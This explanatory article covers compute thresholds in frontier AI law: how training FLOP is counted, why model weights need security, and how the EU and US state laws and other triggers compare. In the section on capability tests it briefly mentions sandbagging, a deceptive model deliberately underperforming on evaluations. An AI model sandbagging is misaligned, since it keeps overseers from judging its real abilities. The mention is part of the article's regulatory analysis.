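# Compute thresholds in frontier AI law: transparency duties and the security of model weights

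## Training compute, model weights and the laws that refer to them

A compute threshold is a legal rule that bases an artificial intelligence developer's duties on the amount of computation used to train its model. The United States government introduced one in 2023, the European Union followed in 2024, and South Korea and several US states have since written their own. All of them set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reach. Developers above the threshold have to publish how they manage severe risks, report certain incidents to the government and address the security of the trained model, which is a file that a thief could copy. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, suggests that only a few developers and models now meet the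 tests in those laws, though the number could rise quickly before 2030.

### How training produces weights

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with input text. The program splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), converts each token into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

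Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. The program predicts the next token in a text and compares its prediction with the actual one. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold whatever the model has learned, from grammar to programming to some chemistry. Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's answers are scored and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. These later rounds turn a text predictor into an assistant and teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

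The legal definition of a model weight follows the technical one. California's law defines it as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs", according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that gave New York's law its final form, adopts the same words.

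### Counting the work

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It does not depend on speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, so training the same model in the same way on slower chips takes longer but uses the same training compute. The US state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot stay below a compute threshold by training with whole numbers.

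A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run from two figures that developers know in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Two come from processing the token, when the program multiplies a signal by each weight and adds the product to a running sum. Working out the corrections adds about four more, because the program has to trace the error back both to the weights of each layer and to the signals that entered it. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and for models that use only part of their weights for any one token, the formula includes only that part.

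Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 80,000 times higher. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, would need about 17 trillion tokens. That run would take over 3,000 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, or about 116 days on 10,000 such chips if they were never idle. In practice chips are idle some of the time, so the run would take longer. The American threshold is ten times the European one, which corresponds to ten times as much text for a model of the same size, or a little over three times as many parameters and three times as much text.

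### What a thief gains from a weight file

After training, a model's weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at the common size of two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the files leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. New York's law originally covered only models whose training compute had cost more than 100 million dollars, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, which gives some idea of the sum. Salaries, failed experiments and data add to it. Running a finished model takes far less compute. A 1,000-token answer from a trillion-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 10^15 operations, so the compute for one training run at the American threshold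 would be enough for about 50 billion such answers. The thief does need suitable code and hardware. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about twenty AI chips with 100 gigabytes each, which is a modest purchase for a company or a government. Training at this scale requires a cluster with thousands more chips.

The developer also cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used. Ordinary customers send their requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them, block suspicious ones and close accounts. A thief runs the copy on their own machines, where the developer can do none of this and cannot recall the copy.

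The safeguards inside a model offer little protection once someone else holds the weights. A model learns in the later rounds of training to refuse, for example, to help with a nerve agent, and that behavior is stored in the weights with everything else it learned. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away with examples in which the model complies, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Researchers have done this repeatedly with models whose weights are public. Many providers also screen requests and answers with separate filters, but these run on the provider's servers, so a thief can run the model without them.

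Model weights do not contain the training data in usable form, the engineers' know-how or the developer's next model, so a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. That may matter little to a thief who wants one particular dangerous ability.

### Open weights, closed weights and distillation

Most of the strongest commercial models have closed weights, which means the developer keeps the files private and sells access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Publication gives the public nearly everything a thief would get by stealing the weights. Outside researchers can study the model, and firms can adapt it and run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. However, the developer can never recall the published weights or monitor how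 people use them.

The US state laws allow open release. California defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. An open-weight developer above the threshold must therefore make the same disclosures as a closed one. The passage on weight security covers only "unreleased model weights", because weights that are already public don't need protection from theft.

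Outsiders can also copy some of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer puts a great many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model acquires part of the stronger one's ability at a much lower cost, and its training compute may be far below a threshold that the stronger model exceeded.

### The instruments and their status

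The table lists the main instruments with a compute threshold, in order of date, with their status at the beginning of December 2026.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | October 2023 | Not in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
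| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Passage in August 2024 | Never law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, by decree | January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | 19 December 2025; amendment of 27 March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
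| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Mid-2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Introduction on 23 July 2026 | Bill in the House, under revision |

The American threshold comes from President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The order lasted fifteen months. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the thresholds in the state bills to that order. California's SB 1047 was the first of these bills and went furthest. It would have imposed duties on data centre operators and required developers to be able to shut a model down. After the bill was vetoed, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, a lighter law that relies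 mainly on disclosure.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendment dropped the 100-million-dollar cost test and brought the definitions into line with California's. The law firm Wiley Rein gives the dates in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the state's official code, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), confirms that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and that the Attorney General announced a unit for AI enforcement on 17 November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that have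 to register. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time, with much the same rules and one large addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party.

The three state laws use a common vocabulary. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one, so the law can cover a company before its training run exceeds the threshold, if the company intends to exceed it. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the preceding year. A university spin-off that used a large grant of computing time to train a frontier model, but had no sales, would be a frontier developer without most of the obligations.

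The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is presumed to be a "general-purpose model with systemic risk", the top tier of the AI Act, and the European Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that tier. South Korea's parliament left the number out of its statute and had the government set it by decree, which makes the number easier to change.

No federal statute in the United States contains a compute threshold. The closest is a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's compute threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any later substantial modification, which is how the states count them too. Under the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER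 Act* (2026), a large frontier developer is one that over 36 months took in more than 50 million dollars and spent at least 1 billion dollars on AI development. The bill would therefore cover a laboratory that spends heavily from investors' money but does not yet earn 500 million dollars a year, which the state laws would not.

The bill matters to the states because it could preempt, or override, their laws. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are most of what the state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports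 that the full text had not appeared by the end of the month and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate to oppose HB 286, a bill with the same 10^26 threshold. The bill then did not pass the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still at an early stage when CSIS surveyed them in mid-2026.

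The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system, sets its thresholds in dollars rather than operations. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and whose operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As computing becomes cheaper, a developer can perform more operations before reaching the training-cost threshold, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations does not change with price.

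## Why lawmakers use training compute as the trigger

A law that puts special duties on the most powerful AI models has to define which models those are. Industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognize such a category, though they use different names for it, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. The usual way to draw the boundary is with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule: a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny when the quantity is higher. Such rules are common in other fields. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have at least $250 billion in assets, because a bank's assets roughly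 indicate how much damage its failure would do.

Lawmakers are worried about the capacity of AI models to contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid. Nobody can measure that capacity directly, so they use training compute as a substitute. The argument is that more training compute yields a more capable model, which can do more harm. Developers can also estimate compute before training and measure it easily, and outsiders can partly check it. Training a model above the threshold is so expensive that only a few rich companies have to comply.

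### From compute to ability

The first link rests on scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. They relate training compute to loss, the error in a model's predictions. A common form is:

loss ≈ floor + constant / compute^b

The floor is the error that no amount of training would remove, and b is a small positive number. If b were 0.1, using ten times as much compute, the step from the European threshold to the American one, would reduce the part of the loss above the floor by about a fifth. The relation holds only if the developer increases model size and the amount of training text in suitable proportion.

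Loss is a technical quantity, however, and lawmakers care about what a model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organization, treats loss and ability separately because ability improves less smoothly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will show a sudden gain even when the underlying improvement was gradual. The article responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the relevant ones, since a sum is either right or wrong. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although some of these reversals disappeared with further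 scaling. A regulator can therefore expect a model trained with 10^26 operations to be more capable overall than one trained by the same methods with 10^25, but cannot tell from the compute figure which abilities it has.

Caputo (2025) explains that governments can use scaling laws to roughly predict what a new model will be able to do from what went into it, but only while developers make progress mainly through pre-training, the long first round in which a model learns to predict text. That began to change in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On many tasks, o1 did better when it used more computation to answer, and a training compute threshold does not count that computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a smaller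 version of o1. It outperformed many leading models in programming and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that SB 1047 would have required for coverage.

Since then, reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have both become more important. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, but add that it remains important. The state laws count reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations, but not computation at the time of use.

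### From ability to harm

More able models can do more harm for two reasons. First, many abilities can be used for good or bad purposes. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. Second, people use more able models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out this reasoning, but concludes that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, and these imperfections add up.

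Much of the risk a model poses depends on factors outside it: how many people want to cause harm and how skilled they are, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals, utilities and governments can withstand an attack. The same model could therefore pose quite different risks to two societies.

Specialized models are a further difficulty. Brundage and colleagues note that a system trained on certain kinds of data may be dangerous in one field and still do poorly on tests of general ability. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the separate threshold made sense, because researchers had established few scaling laws for biological models and data quality matters more for them. The state laws cover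 only general-purpose models.

No one derived the European threshold of 10^25 operations or the American threshold of 10^26 from a measurement of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no machine learning research had found that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The thresholds make more sense relative to the strongest models of their time. In July 2024, when Heim and Koessler wrote, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the American threshold applied to models that did not yet exist and whose abilities were uncertain. The European threshold already covered a handful of models, including Inflection-2 and, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

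Of all the links, the one between a model's ability and catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. Researchers can plot loss against compute across many training runs, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes to plot against ability.

### Early, cheap and partly checkable

The stronger reasons for using training compute are practical. A developer plans a run that will use tens of thousands of chips for months in detail, so it knows beforehand roughly how many operations the run will take. The law can therefore apply before the model exists. For instance, a thief could copy a model during training, so a developer that expects to reach 10^26 operations can tighten its security before the run begins. Compute is also easy to measure, since the developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of how the chips were used.

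Outsiders can partly verify how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can check the customer's figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler consider this a considerable advantage over capability tests, which may require access to the model itself. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company keeps a record. Even with a complete record, someone has to decide which operations count towards training each model.

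Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about 7 million dollars at 10^25 operations and 70 million at 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments, so developing such a model would cost more. Few universities or start-ups could afford it. However, according to figures they cite, the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If that continued, the 70-million-dollar run would cost less than 10 million after about six and a half years. A fixed threshold would then cover developers that lawmakers had meant to exempt.

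### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to these weaknesses by limiting what a compute threshold decides. They propose that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties. Compute is crude but easy to establish, so it should determine which developers have to notify the government, test their models and assess the risks. The test results should then determine which protective measures a developer has to take. A developer might have to secure a model as a precaution just because it exceeds the threshold, but should be free to relax the security if the model turns out to be harmless.

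US environmental regulators work in a similar way. They first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level, and carry out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

Heim and Koessler would leave compute out of most AI rules. Discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one, so rules on these problems do not need a compute threshold.

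The Institute for Law and AI's article takes much the same position. It treats a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and recommends that every threshold come with a procedure for updating it. It goes further than Heim and Koessler in discussing how compute could be used under existing law, without a statutory threshold. A court hearing a negligence claim might take a very large training run as a sign that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and a government agency might use compute as one indicator when assessing a threat to national security.

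A compute threshold can fail in two ways. It can cover harmless models, whose developers then write unnecessary reports, or it can miss a dangerous model, which nobody is then required to examine. The second failure is more serious for a law based on disclosure. The uncertain link between ability and harm leads mainly to unnecessary reports, at least for general-purpose models. But the link between compute and ability is also weakening, as o1-mini illustrates, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

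### The other possible triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts thresholds into four groups, based on the developer (its number of employees, for example), the cost of development, the model's properties or the model's impact. The report advises lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. A legislature worried about cyberattacks might test how well models find software vulnerabilities, while one worried about society's dependence on a single model might count its commercial users.

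The table compares five candidates.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the figure is available | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The work done in training | As an estimate before training; exactly at the end | Leave parts of the development process out of the count |
| Capability tests | What the model can do on selected tasks | During and after training | Choose favorable tests, train the model to underperform, or avoid testing |
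| Training cost | The money spent on training | As an estimate before training; exactly at the end | Use low internal prices or leave out expenses |
| Number of users | The model's reach | After release | Hard to game for a hosted service, but nobody can fully count the users of an open-weight model |
| Company size | Staff, revenue or spending | At any time, from company records | Divide the business among several legal entities |

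Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers want to know, but they are also the hardest trigger to write into a statute. Small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably. A model that fails a test may also succeed once someone finds a better prompt, so testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent. Developers can choose which tests to run or train a model to do badly on them, and a deceptive model might underperform on its own, which researchers call sandbagging.

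Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these abilities, so the loss of information could be serious. The objection is much weaker when compute has already brought a developer under the law and the tests only determine what it must do next.

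Training cost is a similar measure to compute, but it depends on prices. Two developers could perform the same number of operations and report different costs because one bought chips at a discount or designed its own. Both measures also depend on accounting rules. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), rules that leave out discarded branches of training and repeated computations would let developers keep substantial parts of their work from oversight.

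The number of users is a good trigger for risks that grow as more people use a product. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny above 45 million monthly users in the Union. A user threshold would not help against theft, because a thief can steal a model before it has any users.

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures in what they call a first-pass ranking. Training compute received only a medium score for its correlation with risk, behind capability tests and direct estimates of risk. But it was the only measure that scored high on ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention and outside verification and was also available to a regulator before development. These are the judgments of two researchers who favor compute thresholds, and the high score for resistance to circumvention looks more generous now than it did before o1 was released.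 Still, they describe a real trade-off, since the measures that track risk more closely are available later and cost more to obtain.

Regulated companies also value predictability, which Brundage and colleagues suggest is one reason thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending are common in regulation. They themselves define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition suits research and policy discussion, but if a law used it, a company would need to know how its competitors' latest models had scored to find out whether it had legal duties.

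### Why the states added a revenue test

The California report advised caution about criteria based on the developer rather than the model. Head count, for example, is a poor guide to what a developer's models can do. A company with a hundred employees can train one of the strongest models in the world, while a supermarket chain with a hundred thousand may train none. Revenue has the same defect because it measures commercial success, not a model's capabilities.

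The three states nevertheless added a revenue test of 500 million dollars, but they use it only to decide how much a frontier developer must do. Coverage under the law depends on compute alone, so a supermarket chain that trains no frontier model has no duties, whatever its revenue. This fits the report's broader principle of proportionality, under which the burden on an organization should match the risk and leave it with enough resources to comply.

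The revenue test also helps offset the falling price of computation. If a run of 10^26 operations one day costs less than 10 million dollars, many small companies and some universities will be able to afford one and become frontier developers, but the heavier duties will still fall only on companies with large revenues. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law and AI (2025) defended thresholds as a way to keep policy narrow and proportionate, but warned that numerical ones are particularly likely to become obsolete. Adding a revenue test makes this happen more slowly, though lawmakers will still need to revise the thresholds.

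Revenue is fairly hard to disguise because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. Counting affiliates' revenue also stops a parent company from avoiding the threshold by placing its model in a subsidiary with no sales. But a revenue threshold misses laboratories funded by investors rather than sales, and their models might be just as attractive to thieves as an established company's.

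### Designation by an authority

A legislature can also let an official decide which models the law covers, and the EU combines this approach with its compute threshold. The AI Act's test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to meet this test. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

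To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission has to consider, including:

- the number of parameters and the amount and quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, and its capabilities
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
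- its number of registered end users

Designation could bring a small model such as o1-mini, which a compute threshold misses, under the Act. But the Commission can hardly judge a model's capabilities or reach before the model exists, so the power works best after training and often after release. The Commission also needs staff who can tell which of many smaller models deserve attention. Heim and Koessler noted that the Act leaves "equivalent" capabilities or impact undefined, which made the compute threshold the most concrete route into the top tier.

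The US federal government has adopted a way of designating models that has no public criteria. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on the cybersecurity risks of the strongest models, which it calls "covered frontier models". The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for identifying these models (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It contains no definition that developers could apply themselves. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with other officials.

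The order also called for a voluntary framework by 1 August. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners". Pillsbury adds that this access comes with protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and security. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

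Secret tests are harder to game than public ones because developers cannot train their models to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. They could also identify a dangerous model regardless of its training compute. But a developer cannot tell whether the rules apply to its model without asking, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats similar models alike.

There is disagreement about how voluntary the system is in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal legislation on AI safety, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The order does not give the government power to block releases, so if the group is right, the government was relying on pressure or some other authority. In June, Ropes & Gray (2026) had described the order as "voluntary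 in form" and noted that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to identify which companies work at the frontier instead of which models are dangerous. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose that a law should apply to any developer that spent more than a set amount, for example 1 billion dollars, on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

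Their main argument is that much of the risk comes from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, which a foreign government could steal and use to build its own powerful model. It might hire a saboteur. It might run many small models as a team, none of which exceeds a compute threshold, or combine a strong general model with a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. A law that applies only to individual models above a certain size would not cover these risks.

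Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that widely used AI systems are more like financial services than drugs, because these systems change constantly and face new attacks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a sound loan or deposit can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank.

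A law that covered the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. Instead of requiring a disclosure for each new model, the law could require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and separately on decisions likely to increase the risk substantially.

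Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among several legal entities to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to do this would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They concede that they have no very good answer for those companies, but maintain that the leading developers would still need special rules.

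A spending limit can miss a developer that a compute threshold would catch. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of 70 million dollars each, a company could pay for the computation of fourteen training runs at 10^26 operations and stay below 1 billion dollars if it spent little on anything else. A lower limit would miss fewer such developers, but it would also cover more companies that do ordinary AI research. Spending is also hard to count, because a large technology company would have to separate its spending on general-purpose AI from its spending on search, advertising or self-driving cars. It would have the same incentive to interpret the rules in its favor as a developer that counts operations.

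A law can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that a law could use a model's training compute to identify a developer and then regulate the developer's conduct as a whole, which they call a possible "intermediate step". The state laws come close to that design, since a single frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The federal FRONTIER Act moves further towards their proposal by adding a spending test to its compute threshold.

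## How a model's training compute is counted

All of these laws depend on the developer's own calculation of training compute. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that the field had no standard method for measuring it. The European Commission has since published detailed guidance, while California's legislature set a threshold without specifying how to measure compute. Developers can calculate it from the model's design or from how they used their chips.

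### Two routes to a total

In the architecture-based method, the developer uses the model's design to calculate how many operations it takes to process one token and update the weights, then multiplies this by the number of training tokens. For most language models, this gives the formula given earlier, six operations per parameter per token. The formula omits the operations that relate each token to the others in the same passage, which are a small share of the total unless the passages are very long.

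Take an invented model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

This pre-training run stays below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The developer then trains the model further with reinforcement learning. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. If the answers total 5 trillion tokens, this stage adds 8 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This brings the training total to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold.

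The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Suppose both stages together occupied 50,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds, and that each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and an average utilization of 40%:

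50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

The two totals are within 6% of each other, which is close for estimates of this kind. But the model is so close to the threshold that small errors matter. If utilization had averaged 38% instead of 40%, the hardware-based total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the developer could conclude that the law did not apply.

The easier method depends on what the developer knows. In one worked example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the architecture-based formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, the Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP for an image generator from 200,000 chip-hours of training, assuming 50% utilization.

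The hardware-based figure can be off by a factor of two if a developer uses the chip's peak speed for the wrong number format, because the same chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission wants providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using shorter numbers saves time without lowering the total.

The other is recomputation. To save memory, a program can throw away intermediate results during training and calculate them again later for the corrections. If it recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Pre-training the invented model would then take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold without any reinforcement learning. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count, and SB 53 does not mention it.

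### What the laws include

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a model's training compute includes the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer. The hypothetical model is therefore a frontier model, although its pre-training compute alone would not have been enough to qualify it.

Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. Scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training compute, not of the cumulative total. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model so often that measuring it again each time would be impractical. The second reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown; in the invented example, reinforcement learning adds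 22%. Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so even a count that includes the later stages may understate their effect.

The EU's rule is broader. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider (the AI Act's term for a company that puts a model on the EU market) should in general count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the best. It doesn't have to count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

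Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%, and they should document their assumptions. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have a true total slightly above the European threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler thought the details of measurement were not critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error corresponds to little more than two months of growth. Their argument is reasonable for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a company whose model falls near the threshold.

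A provider must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts then, not when training ends. The notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must still track compute for as long as it develops the model, because the Commission treats the provider's later versions as the same model. A model that starts below the threshold can therefore cross it with an update after release.

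The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission nevertheless bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*, so a provider that counts compute differently risks enforcement action.

### When a company becomes a frontier developer

California's law covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A developer that planned the invented model's reinforcement learning from the start would therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of pre-training, about 58 days before its chips completed 10^26 operations.

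If the developer had at first planned only the pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not yet have been a frontier developer. It would have become one when it decided to add enough reinforcement learning to exceed the threshold. The date therefore depends on the developer's intentions, and to establish it a regulator would have to look at budgets, chip reservations and internal plans.

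The definition does not settle whether a company remains a frontier developer if it starts a run that it expects to exceed the threshold but stops at 3 × 10^25 operations. The company did initiate the training, but it never reached the threshold and no longer intends to.

Unlike the European rules, SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold or is about to. The transparency report it publishes with a new model need not include a compute figure.

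### Discarded runs, merged models and distillation

Much of the computation behind a model happens outside the run that produces its final weights. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the stricter proposal in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which would generally count all the compute a developer uses on a project. SB 53 mentions none of these activities.

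| Activity | European Commission | *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Counts |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Counts | Counts, unless they are free open models from others |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Does not count | Counts if part of the project; basic research is a grey area |
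| Training the teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
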